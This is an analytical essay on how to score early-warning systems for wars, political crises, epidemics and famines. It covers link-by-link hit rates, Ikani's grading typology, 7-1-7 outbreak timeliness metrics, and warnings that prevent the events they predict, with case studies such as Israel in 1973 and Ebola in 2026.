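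Scoring every forecast has the opposite weakness when the events that matter are very rare. Suppose five of 1,500 forecasts concerned wars that broke out, and the analysts had given each a 10% chance. If they had said 90%, the unit's average Brier score would have improved by less than 0.003. Lerch and colleagues also tested scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. When no extreme outcome occurred in the sample, the forecaster who had given extremes the lower probability got the better score, even if the other forecaster was closer to the truth. A unit's everyday record can therefore show whether events it calls "very unlikely" happen one time in ten or one in fifty, but it is weak evidence of how well the unit would foresee an attack unlike any it has faced.

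## Telling a bad warning from one that was ignored

Mandel and Barnes scored what analysts wrote, but a correct forecast protects nobody unless someone acts on it. The forecast can fail to reach a minister, or the minister can disbelieve it, or believe it and do nothing. After a disaster, people tend to call all of these "warning failures", and reformers who don't know which one happened may change a part of the system that was working.

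### A score for each link

A warning works only if someone detects the danger, the warning reaches people who can act, they take it seriously, and they act in time. An evaluator can give each of these four steps its own hit rate, counting only the disasters that reached that step. Suppose that in the invented country of 50 districts, warnings of 7 of the 8 detected disasters reached the district governor, who believed 5 of them and acted in time on 4.

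| Link | Worked | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| Communication | 7 of 8 | 88% | 47–100% |
| Reception | 5 of 7 | 71% | 29–96% |
| Response | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28–99% |
| Whole chain | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

The rate for the whole chain is the product of the four link rates, so it is 40% even though no single link's rate is very low. Someone who knew only the 40% might replace the indicators, but perfect detection would raise it to 50%, while governors who believed every correct warning would raise it to 56%. With only ten disasters, and fewer cases reaching each later link, the intervals are too wide to say with confidence which link is weakest.

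Hit rates alone also make gullible governors look better than they are, because a governor who believes every warning scores 100% for reception despite acting on all 40 false alarms. The cost-loss rule is a fairer test of the response because it depends on what the governor knew at the time. If one warning in six is correct, acting on all of them is right when precautions cost less than a sixth of the loss they would prevent.

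### Ikani's grades

Wars and political crises rarely provide enough cases to calculate hit rates. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) instead proposes giving each case one of five grades on each of three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether the warning was accurate and timely, the process dimension covers whether it reached the right people, and the political dimension covers its reception and the response to it.

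| Grade | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate judgment of the threat | Effective delivery to decision-makers | They accept the warning, consider action and have time to act |
| Near success | Nearly complete, with minor errors | Minor delays, but still time to act | Slight ambiguities, but effective options remain |
| Moderate success/failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delay or confusion reduces the options | Bias or missing detail limits the response, but some action follows |
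| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Little action, because of bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | No effective delivery in time to act | No understanding, no options or no agreement |

Ikani tried the grades on three surprises, using 23 public records such as inquiry reports and leaked documents.

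| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain before COVID-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, the warning failed mainly on its way from the analysts to the people at risk. In 2014 Dutch intelligence got inside the network of Cozy Bear, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence, and in 2015 it told the US National Security Agency. By that summer the FBI knew that the group had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). In September an FBI agent phoned the DNC's switchboard, and the operator transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke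 to the agent doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote an unalarming memo. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. The Obama administration took the warnings seriously once they arrived, but a Senate committee found that it debated what to do without really acting.

The EU collects no intelligence of its own, but in October 2013 its delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. Early in 2014 its consulate in Crimea reported troop movements. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers raised the danger in the EU's highest foreign policy forum. Other governments dismissed the two ministers as "Russia hawks", and several had energy ties with Russia that they wanted to protect.

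Britain did badly on all three dimensions. Since 2010 the government had ranked a major health emergency among the gravest threats, but it had planned for influenza. In its 2018 risk assessment, it scored the impact of an influenza pandemic at 5 out of 5 and that of a new infectious disease at 3. COVID-19 spread more than influenza through people without symptoms, and at first there were no antiviral drugs for it. Scientists and officials had no set procedure for sharing information, and ministers delayed measures because they feared the effect on the economy and public opinion.

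On a scale from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (full success), the American case averages 3.3 and the European one 3.0. Despite these similar averages, the Americans needed a better way to reach the victim, while the Europeans needed ministers willing to listen.

### How firm are the grades?

The middle grades overlap because an "incomplete" analysis can be a moderate success/failure or a significant failure, so two careful readers could easily disagree. Ikani offers the cases as illustrations, and they don't test whether other graders would reach the same results.

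Grades also depend on which warning the evaluator is judging. British officials warned for ten years that a pandemic was likely and the country was unprepared. That strategic warning was right, but the detailed expectations about how the disease would spread were wrong. Ikani's grade of "significant failure" for analysis combines the two. The American grade of "full success" also seems generous. The agencies knew about the break-in early, but the CIA did not tell the White House until August 2016, after the emails had been released, that Putin had ordered an operation to damage Hillary Clinton's campaign.

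The political grade for the EU is the hardest to defend. Ikani allows decision-makers to dismiss a warning if they do so on its substance. In a poll of 905 scholars of international relations on the eve of Russia's intervention, only 14% thought an annexation likely, so ministers who doubted it agreed with most specialists. Energy interests and prejudice against the "hawks" probably mattered too, but an evaluator who knows that the annexation happened will tend to give them too much weight.

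The three cases, like an official inquiry, cover only disasters that happened, so they cannot show how often the same governments were right to dismiss a warning.

### Ukraine in 2022

The American warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine show why each link in the warning chain needs its own score. US intelligence warned that Russia could invade in February 2022, as it did, and that Putin would decide at the last minute. The Biden administration accepted this, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced.

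The analysis deserves the top grade, mainly because the warnings described how the invasion would unfold and events matched them closely. The invasion itself is weaker evidence, since a warning that Russia "could" invade, with the decision left to the last minute, would also have been compatible with peace. Communication deserves a high grade too, because the Americans warned their allies persistently.

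The response to the warning should be graded separately for Washington and for Paris and Berlin. Washington's response was a full success, but Paris and Berlin did poorly, although they had reasons for doubt. US intelligence had been wrong about Iraq two decades earlier, and the fall of Kabul had surprised Washington only months before. A French insider said American intelligence had a reputation for being open to political manipulation.

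Bayes' theorem can show whether an official reasonably discounted a warning or ignored it. Suppose an official in Paris gave an invasion a 10% chance before the American warning. If such a warning is twenty times as likely before a real invasion as before a bluff, the chance rises to 69%. If the official distrusts the source and thinks the warning only twice as likely, the chance rises to 18%. That official could reasonably doubt that Russia would invade, but 18% is still enough to justify modest precautions. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a difficult journey out overland. He was there because he didn't believe Russia would invade, but under the cost-loss rule, being there probably still wasn't justified.

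The response is the hardest link to score. Ikani counts the American warning as a success, although it did not stop the invasion, because decision-makers understood it in time to consider their options. This seems right for the warning, but it leaves open whether Washington and its allies used the time well. The invasion doesn't answer that, because Putin might have gone ahead whatever they did. To grade the response, an evaluator would have to compare what governments did with what they could have done in the time available, and estimate how much difference the alternatives would have made. Until someone does that, it is more honest to record the response as "not scored" than as a success or a failure.

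### Timing the links in an outbreak

Health agencies have more cases to work with, and they can replace some of these judgments with dates. In 2021 Resolve to Save Lives, a health organization, proposed the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to respond. The WHO has included the target in its program for 2025 to 2028.

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, define the dates that start and stop each clock:

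- **Emergence** is the day the first linked patient fell ill, if the disease is not normally present. For a disease that is always around, it is the day cases rose above the usual level by a predetermined amount.
- **Detection** is the day any source first recorded the event in any system.
- **Notification** is the day someone first reported it to a public health authority responsible for acting.
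- **Response** ends on the day the last of seven early actions is complete. These are starting an investigation, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients and controlling infection in clinics, starting protective measures in the community, informing the public, and setting up coordination.

The target does not separately time how long officials take to accept a report. If an official receives a report and doesn't believe it, the notification still counts as on time, and the delay counts against the response.

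Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Two later studies did the same for Cambodia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*) and Thailand (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*). The Thai study covered far more events. The last column multiplies the three rates to give the share of events that would meet every target if success at each stage were independent of success at the others.

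| | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% | 19% |
| Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% | 47% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% | 52% |

Thailand met each of its targets for detection, notification and response at least 73% of the time, but met all three for only half its events. The combined figure gives little idea of where to spend money, while the separate rates suggest that notification most needs improvement. But for the most dangerous diseases, which Thai law requires officials to report within three hours, notification was on time for 95% of events and response for 99%, while detection was on time for only 71%. A country worried mainly about catastrophic outbreaks should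 therefore work on detection rather than notification.

In the five countries, officials also listed what had slowed them down. Of 41 obstacles to detection, 25 were in clinics or communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Obstacles to notification and response were most often at district or state level. In 80% of events, responders took some action within a day of notification, but finishing all seven actions took longer, partly because officials lacked money they could spend quickly. In Nigeria, a fund for investigating outbreaks cut the median response time from six days to two.

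Links can also improve at different speeds. In Cambodia, the share of events with a timely response rose from four of eight in 2023 to all 23 in the first seven months of 2025. Timely detection rose more slowly, from 57% in 2023 to 63% in 2024 and probably 65% in 2025. The Cambodian study gives the 2025 figure as 8 of 23 (35%), but it also reports a median detection time of five days for that year, which is impossible if only 35% took seven days or less. The 8 are probably the events that missed the target, because the study's total for the whole period adds up if 15 of the 23 were on time.

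### What the dates leave open

Someone still has to decide how fast is fast enough, even though dates look more objective than grades. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, timed 83 outbreaks that African countries reported in 2024. Under the guidelines they used, detection should take less than three days, and 40% of the outbreaks met that limit. Three-quarters were detected in seven days or less, so nearly twice as many would have met a seven-day limit.

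Moussana and colleagues also count an outbreak as detected when the first patient arrives at a health facility, even if nobody there recognizes the disease. The time staff take to recognize it then counts toward notification. By this measure, one meningitis outbreak took nine days to detect and 103 days to notify. Under the 7-1-7 definition, some of those 103 days might count as detection, depending on when someone first recorded the event.

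The dates often don't exist. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* could calculate detection times for only 184 of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. Officials may also have handled the poorly documented outbreaks worst, in which case the 62% with detection times make the system look better than it was.

The 2026 Ebola-type epidemic in central Africa shows how much the verdict on a warning system can depend on which places the evaluator counts as part of it. In *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) report that Uganda met every target. Its outbreak emerged on 8 May, officials detected and reported it on 14 May, and they completed the early actions on 16 May. But the epidemic had begun in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase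 of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* dates the earliest known illness there to 24 April. A social media post about unexplained deaths followed on 5 May, and the province received an official alert on 8 May. The first laboratory tests looked for other diseases, including the more familiar Zaire type of Ebola, and came back negative. A laboratory in Kinshasa found the virus on 14 May.

If the post of 5 May counts as detection, Congo took 11 days to detect the outbreak and three to notify, and missed both targets. If the laboratory result counts, detection took 20 days and notification came six days before it, so the notification time makes no sense as a score. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in 67 of Congo's health zones. Uganda's perfect score is fair, because Uganda could not detect patients in another country, but it gives almost no information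 about how well the region's warning system worked.

The target is also based on the assumption that speed saves lives. Resolve to Save Lives' *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025) tested this on 84 Ugandan outbreaks from 2017 to 2022. Slower detection was associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks. Slower notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths, probably because officials report severe outbreaks faster. Time to first response was not significantly associated with outcomes.

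This is decent evidence for the detection target and weaker evidence for the other two, though it doesn't show that they are useless. If the worst outbreaks also get the fastest response, a real benefit of speed might not show up in the figures. Even the result for detection may be partly arithmetic, because an outbreak that goes unnoticed for a month has lasted at least a month. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found that Uganda detected and reported outbreaks faster than the African region as a whole in 2018, yet its outbreaks lasted longer.

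### Who answers for a broken link

A low score for a link doesn't mean the people working on it did badly. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola, the first known patients fell ill about six weeks before a laboratory confirmed a case. *The geography of waiting* reports that 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics, which had weak ties to the national surveillance system. Thai officials likewise named patients' delay in seeking care as a main obstacle. Surveillance staff can't make people visit a doctor, but they can bring private clinics into the system. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* says detection within seven days may rarely be possible for a few diseases, and suggests comparing results by disease.

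Separate scores can also make it too easy to excuse people. Analysts who issue a vague warning can say afterwards that they warned and nobody listened. Under Ikani's typology, the politicians' disbelief would count against them. Grabo would put more of the blame on the analysts, since in her view a warning doesn't exist until the decision-maker finds it convincing. It is probably fairest to hold analysts responsible for giving a clear probability and the reasons behind it, and decision-makers for what they did with that probability. If the probability was below the cost-loss ratio, a minister who did nothing made a sound decision, and any fault lies in the estimate.

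An evaluator can divide responsibility this way only if both sides kept written records. In a column republished by Small Wars Journal, Haddick argues that policymakers who receive a warning should either change their policies or acknowledge why they chose not to. A short note of their reasons, written at the time, would let an evaluator tell whether a minister weighed the warning and rejected it or never read it.

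Officials who expect punishment will write such notes defensively, and the same pressure can distort the dates in a 7-1-7 review. In the five-country study, the officials responsible for detecting and responding to the outbreaks supplied the dates, and their countries chose which events to review. Moving the date of emergence by two days can turn a miss into a success. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* therefore recommends "non-punitive, honest, transparent assessment". In Thailand's study, eight consultants trained in field epidemiology checked the data for every event.

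## Warnings that prevent the event they predict

A minister's written reasons can show that the minister believed a warning and acted on it, but not whether the action worked. If it did, the disaster never came and the warning goes into the two-by-two table as a false alarm, so more effective responses make the warnings look less accurate.

### Two systems with the same record

Suppose a system issues 100 warnings, 60 of which would be followed by a disaster if nobody acted. Officials act on every warning and prevent 48 of these disasters, so 12 still occur. The record has 12 hits and 88 false alarms, although only 40 warnings were mistaken.

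A second country issues its 100 warnings at random and has no effective response. Disasters follow 12 of the warnings. In both countries, another 108 disasters occur on the 900 occasions without a warning.

| | Good system, if nobody had acted | Good system, as recorded | Random warnings, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms | 40 | 88 | 88 |
| Misses | 108 | 108 | 108 |
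| Hit rate | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm ratio | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Peirce's score | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

No score can separate the last two columns, because all four cells are the same in both. If p is the share of warnings that would have been correct had nobody acted, and e is the share of those threats that action prevents, then the share of warnings that come true is p(1 − e). The record gives only this product, 0.12, which fits p = 12% with action that prevents nothing, p = 30% with action that prevents 60% of the threats, or p = 60% with action that prevents 80% of them.

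An evaluator who knew e could calculate p as 0.12 / (1 − e), but small errors in e change p a great deal. For example, 40% of the warnings were correct if action works 70% of the time, but 80% were correct if it works 85% of the time.

This mistake can lead an agency to drop its best warnings. Suppose the agency also has an indicator for threats that nobody can stop, and 30% of that indicator's warnings come true. On the record, this indicator looks two and a half times as reliable as the good system, yet acting on it achieves nothing. Acting on 100 of the good system's warnings prevents 48 disasters, so under the cost-loss rule it is worthwhile whenever precautions for each warning cost less than 48% of the loss from a disaster.

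Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, so a tornado warning that isn't followed by a tornado is a real false alarm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* attributes a 4% to 11% reduction in deaths to the fall in the national false alarm ratio between 1986 and 2004. An agency that warns of wars or epidemics could end up cutting the warnings that worked if it tried to reduce its false alarms in the same way, because a warning that prevents the event can also be counted as a false alarm.

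### From Merton to McCarthy

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that a public prediction becomes part of the situation, and that people's response to it may keep it from coming true. One of his examples was Marx's forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated while workers grew poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organize, which slowed the trend.

In 1948 Merton named the opposite case the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his parable, depositors hear a rumor that a sound bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank insolvent. He called a prediction that prevents its own event "suicidal", though "self-defeating" is now the more common word.

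Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty. Ikani quotes McCarthy's 1994 remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they give decision-makers time to avert or deter the threat. In the good system above, 48 of the 60 correct warnings (80%) look like false alarms.

McCarthy's remark doesn't imply that most apparent false alarms are successes, though an agency with a poor record may be tempted to claim that it does. In the good system, 48 of the 88 apparent false alarms (55%) are successes. If only 20 of the 100 warnings had been correct, and action had prevented 16 of those disasters, the remark would be just as true, but only 16 of the 96 apparent false alarms (17%) would be successes.

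### Israel in 1973

In 1973 Israel's army was mostly reservists, who needed about two days to mobilize. In April a Mossad source in Cairo, Ashraf Marwan, reported that Egypt would attack in mid-May. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, military intelligence told the cabinet that the probability was "very low". The army still called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, in an alert known as Blue-White. No attack came in May. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and 2,656 Israelis died in the war.

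Historians and officials disagree about what happened in May, and each explanation gives the warning a different score.

| Why no war came in May | Score for the April warning |
|---|---|
| Egypt did not intend to attack then | False alarm |
| Israel's preparations deterred Egypt | Success, recorded as a false alarm |
| Diplomacy averted an attack | Correct, but the peace was not due to Israel's response |
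| Egypt postponed the attack until October | Hit if the window is six months, false alarm if it is one |

The Washington Institute describes Israel's earlier mobilizations as false alarms. According to an account published by the CIA (2012), negotiations had "seemingly averted" an attack in May. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue against deterrence, which it describes as the commonly accepted view in Israel and the West. It concludes that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, and that the army had called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, Israel made hardly any response to the warning that could have deterred an attack.

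The deterrence explanation seems the weakest. When Israeli leaders met on 3 October, they knew that Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. Egyptian and Syrian commanders did not agree on a provisional date until late August. These facts suggest that the two countries were not ready for a joint attack in May. According to another account published by the CIA (2012), the agency had "credible information" in May that Sadat, Egypt's president, was serious about war, but he could have been serious without planning to attack that month.

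*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* adds that the government reacted to the spring's news by ordering the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. The news was a good strategic warning, but Israel ignored it when the time came.

At the meeting on 3 October, Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, explained the Egyptian buildup as an exercise. He reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir that his service had been right in May, and he judged the risk of war to be low. She shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

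The success in May was poor evidence for this judgment. Analysts who could read Sadat's intentions would have forecast peace in May, but so would analysts who forecast peace every month. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, so the Israelis could not tell from the result which kind of analysts they had.

A peaceful May should have reduced Israel's fear of Egypt by less than it did. Suppose someone in April gave Egypt a 30% chance of intending to attack in May, and thought that Israel's measures had a 50% chance of deterring a real attack. The chance of a peaceful May was 85%, made up of a 70% chance that Egypt did not intend to attack and a 15% chance that it did but was deterred. After a peaceful May, the chance that Egypt had intended to attack is 15 / 85, or 18%. That chance falls to zero only if the measures could not have deterred an attack.

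Egypt also created false alarms. Copple describes yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, which began in the late 1960s and were meant to get the Israelis used to surges of troops. Shortly before the war, Egypt called up reservists for the exercise and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. An evaluator who counts earlier exercises that ended without war, to estimate how often such a buildup leads to war, should therefore account for the fact that Egypt chose how many to hold.

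Ikani notes that Israeli leaders hesitated to mobilize before the Yom Kippur War because it would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, making the warning self-fulfilling. On the morning of 6 October, Meir knew that an attack was coming but refused to strike first because, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, she feared losing American support. If she had ordered the strike, nobody could have proved afterwards that Egypt and Syria had been about to attack.

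### Forecasts that change the outcome

Financial indicators can lose their predictive value in the same way. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments or their creditors may react to an indicator and avoid the crisis, so a system that works at first may stop working once economists publish it. They call this a version of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another. They also note that policymakers tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the last crisis. The indicators with the best record may therefore be the first to fail.

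Suppose an indicator gives an alarm in 100 country-years, 20 of which would lead to a crisis without intervention. Another 18 crises occur in the 900 country-years without an alarm. A crisis is ten times as likely after an alarm (20% against 2%). Governments then begin to act on every alarm and prevent nine in ten of the crises that would have followed. Two crises now follow the 100 alarms, the same 2% rate as without an alarm. An economist who tests the indicator on the new data would call it worthless. If governments believed the economist and stopped reacting, the crises would return.

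Berg and Pattillo also mention the reverse. If investors all watch one variable, a bad reading can cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. If the published alarms drove lenders away and raised the number of crises from 20 to 40, the indicator would appear twice as good as before, even though its only effect was to cause 20 more crises.

Neither effect is likely to explain the weak forecasts for 1997, because the models were too new for governments or investors to have relied on them.

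Computer scientists study this under the name "performative prediction", from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. They write the loss of a forecasting rule θ as its average loss on data from the world that exists once people use the rule:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Unlike in ordinary forecasting, the distribution of the data here depends on the forecasting rule. A rule is "performatively stable" if it is the best rule for the data that results from using it. "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that repeatedly refitting a rule to new data leads to a stable one if the forecasts affect the data weakly enough.

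Suppose an epidemic has a 60% chance if nobody acts, and publishing a forecast of p reduces the chance to 0.6 × (1 − p), because more people take precautions when the forecast is higher. If a forecaster publishes 60%, epidemics happen 24% of the time. If the forecaster then refits to that result and publishes 24%, the rate rises to 46%. Further refitting settles at 37.5%, where the forecast equals the actual rate of epidemics.

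| Published forecast | Chance of an epidemic afterwards | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 0.31 |
| 41% | 35% | 0.23 |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.23 |

The forecast of 60% is the honest estimate of the chance of an epidemic if nobody acts. It leads to the fewest epidemics but gets the worst score. If a health agency paid its forecasters by their Brier scores, they would earn more for forecasts that lead to more epidemics.

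Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model for predicting patients' outcomes can harm them and still look accurate. If doctors withhold an intensive treatment from patients predicted to die soon, those patients do die soon, and the prediction looks correct.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Warnings that gave a 60% probability and came true 12% of the time are badly calibrated, but they may have helped people prevent some of the events. The probabilities may also have been too high from the start, so an evaluator needs a separate estimate of how often the events would have happened without the warnings.

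### Estimating what an alert could have prevented

An evaluator can avoid this problem by applying an alarm rule to data from a time when nobody was acting on the rule. Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues (2004) did this in *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection*, using 687,903 confirmed malaria cases from health facilities in ten Ethiopian districts between 1990 and 2000. They scored each rule without defining an epidemic, using "potentially prevented cases", the number of cases that a response to the rule's alerts might have prevented.

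An alert went out when cases stayed above a threshold for two weeks in a row. Control measures such as spraying houses took effect two weeks later and worked for eight weeks, or 24 in another version. During that period, they reduced cases to the seasonal average, or to one standard deviation below it in a more optimistic version.

Suppose the seasonal average is 100 cases a week, and the eight weeks after the measures take effect bring 120, 180, 260, 220, 150, 110, 90 and 80 cases. The excess, all in the first six weeks, is 20 + 80 + 160 + 120 + 50 + 10, or 440 cases. If the district's whole record contains 2,000 excess cases, this alert could have prevented 22% of them.

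The simplest rule, which raised an alert when cases exceeded a fixed percentile for the same week in other years, did best overall. The last column below gives the share of excess cases that the same number of randomly timed alerts would cover, calculated from eight weeks of protection per alert in a 49-week Ethiopian year.

| Percentile used as threshold | Alerts per year | Excess cases potentially prevented | Same number of random alerts |
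|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.46 | 25.9% | 7.5% |
| 90th | 0.53 | 27.8% | 8.7% |
| 85th | 0.72 | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| 80th | 0.79 | 32.6% | 12.9% |
| 75th | 0.90 | 31.2% | 14.7% |
| 70th | 0.97 | 29.7% | 15.8% |

Spraying every year in the best fixed week would have prevented 28.4%, which the percentile rule matched with about half as many alerts.

Lowering the threshold below the 80th percentile reduces the share of cases potentially prevented. After each alert, the rule excludes further alerts for six months, on the assumption that the first response will prevent another epidemic in that time. An alert triggered by a small rise in cases can therefore block a second alert when the real epidemic arrives. In Nazareth district, going from the 80th to the 75th percentile cut the share of cases potentially prevented from 34.0% to 18.7%. This measure therefore accounts for a harm from false alarms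 that a hit rate leaves out.

One of the method's main weaknesses is that it assumes how well the measures work instead of measuring it. Teklehaimanot and colleagues note that nobody knows what share of cases a given measure averts. The ranking of the rules hardly changed when the researchers varied the assumptions, so the comparison between rules is more reliable than the percentages.

Second, they acknowledge that health workers may already have been responding to malaria during those years, in some places using similar rules. If workers had sprayed whenever cases passed the 75th percentile, the recorded peaks after those alerts would be smaller, and there would appear to have been few cases for the rule to prevent. The method works only if responses to the warnings have not already changed the record.

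Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Weather-based prediction of Plasmodium falciparum malaria in epidemic-prone regions of Ethiopia II*, used the same measure to compare alerts based on observed cases with alerts based on cases predicted four weeks ahead from rainfall and temperature. At a threshold of one standard deviation above the average, observed cases gave 0.65 alerts a year and could have prevented 29.8% of the excess, compared with 0.60 alerts a year and 27.3% for predicted cases. Predicting four weeks ahead therefore reduced the preventable share only slightly. But the predictions underestimated the highest peaks, which is a more serious fault for anyone concerned mainly with the worst epidemics.

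### Comparing places that acted with places that did not

A comparison between places that acted on warnings and places that did not will understate the benefit of acting, because officials act where the danger is greatest. Suppose governors act on 50 of 100 warnings, and that without action disaster would strike in 80% of those cases and 40% of the others. If action prevents half of the disasters, 20 will occur where governors acted and 20 where they did not, so the comparison will show no benefit even though action prevented 20 disasters.

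Hospital records can mislead in the same way. Models trained on data about pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma, because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A doctor who treated asthma patients less urgently because of that prediction would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

Statisticians who work on clinical prediction models correct for this by scoring the model only on untreated patients and giving more weight to those who would normally have been treated. Suppose governors can tell strong warnings from weak ones, and act on 40 of 50 strong warnings and 10 of 50 weak ones.

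| | Warnings nobody acted on | Disasters that followed | Weight | Weighted disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warnings | 10 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Weak warnings | 40 | 16 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 24 | | 60 |

Each weight is the number of warnings divided by the number that nobody acted on. Without weighting, 24 in 50 warnings (48%) appear correct, but weighting gives the true figure of 60 in 100 (60%).

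The correction fails if governors act on every strong warning, because no cases without intervention remain to show what would have happened otherwise. It also fails if governors act on information the evaluator lacks, such as an unrecorded rumor. Both problems are worst for catastrophes, because governments rarely ignore their gravest warnings and seldom record every reason for a decision.

The Jamuna flood of July 2020 allowed economists a better comparison because some households in the flooded area did not receive aid. The World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to some 23,000 households before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not. The households that the payments failed to reach may have differed in other ways, but both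 groups faced the same flood. The study measures the benefit of the response, not the accuracy of the forecast, which river gauge readings had already confirmed.

### Cases just above and below the threshold

When districts get help only above a fixed warning threshold, evaluators can compare those just above it with those just below it, which face nearly the same danger. If disasters suddenly become less common just above the threshold, the response probably caused the difference.

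A 2010 study by Douglas Almond and colleagues examined care for newborns in the United States. Hospitals classify babies under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight and tend to give them extra care. Lighter babies are normally more likely to die, yet those just under the threshold were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year than those just above it. An evaluator who looked only at deaths would have concluded that the threshold failed to identify the babies at greater risk.

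A year later, Alan Barreca and colleagues found a flaw. Hospital staff often round a baby's weight to exactly 1,500 grams, and babies recorded at that weight were unusually likely to die. Excluding those babies made the estimated effect much smaller. A warning system is open to the same problem if local officials round a figure, or adjust it to get their district over the threshold.

The method also measures only what happens near the threshold. Extreme threats lie far from it, and a response that works for a moderate threat may fail against them. The method needs many cases on both sides of the threshold as well. The UN's plan for the Jamuna has been activated only twice so far, so such a comparison would take centuries.

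### Choosing at random whom to warn

A randomized trial removes these doubts because it assigns warnings by chance. In 2021, Perry Wilson and colleagues published a trial they had run at six US hospitals. Software detected acute kidney injury in about 6,000 patients, and doctors received an alert for half of them. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the patients with an alert had died, needed dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen, compared with 20.9% of those without one. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of the others.

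Scoring only the software's accuracy would have missed this. But the trial measures the whole process from alert to treatment, so we can't tell from its result whether the alerts, the doctors or the available treatments were at fault.

Rare catastrophes lead to too few warnings for a practical trial of the response. In the invented country of 50 districts, one warning in six is correct. If the response prevented half of the disasters, a trial would need about 240 warnings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The country issues 48 warnings in 20 years, so the trial would last about 200 years.

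Withholding a warning of war or famine at random would also be indefensible. When money is short, officials can still randomize parts of the response, such as which of several equally threatened villages receives cash first. They could then estimate e, the share of harm that action prevents, and use it to correct the record of warnings.

### Famine warnings

Famine warnings are hard to score with any of these methods, because donors often act on the forecasts and their aid can prevent the famine. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded service that began in 1985, places areas in one of five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine, and projects the phase several months ahead.

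Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), studying Ethiopia, and Backer and Billing (2021), studying Africa from 2009 to 2020, compared FEWS NET's projections with the phases it later assigned. Both studies found the projections right most of the time. But an area usually stays in the same phase from one season to the next, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would also be right most of the time. In addition, FEWS NET made both the projections and the later assessments used to check them.

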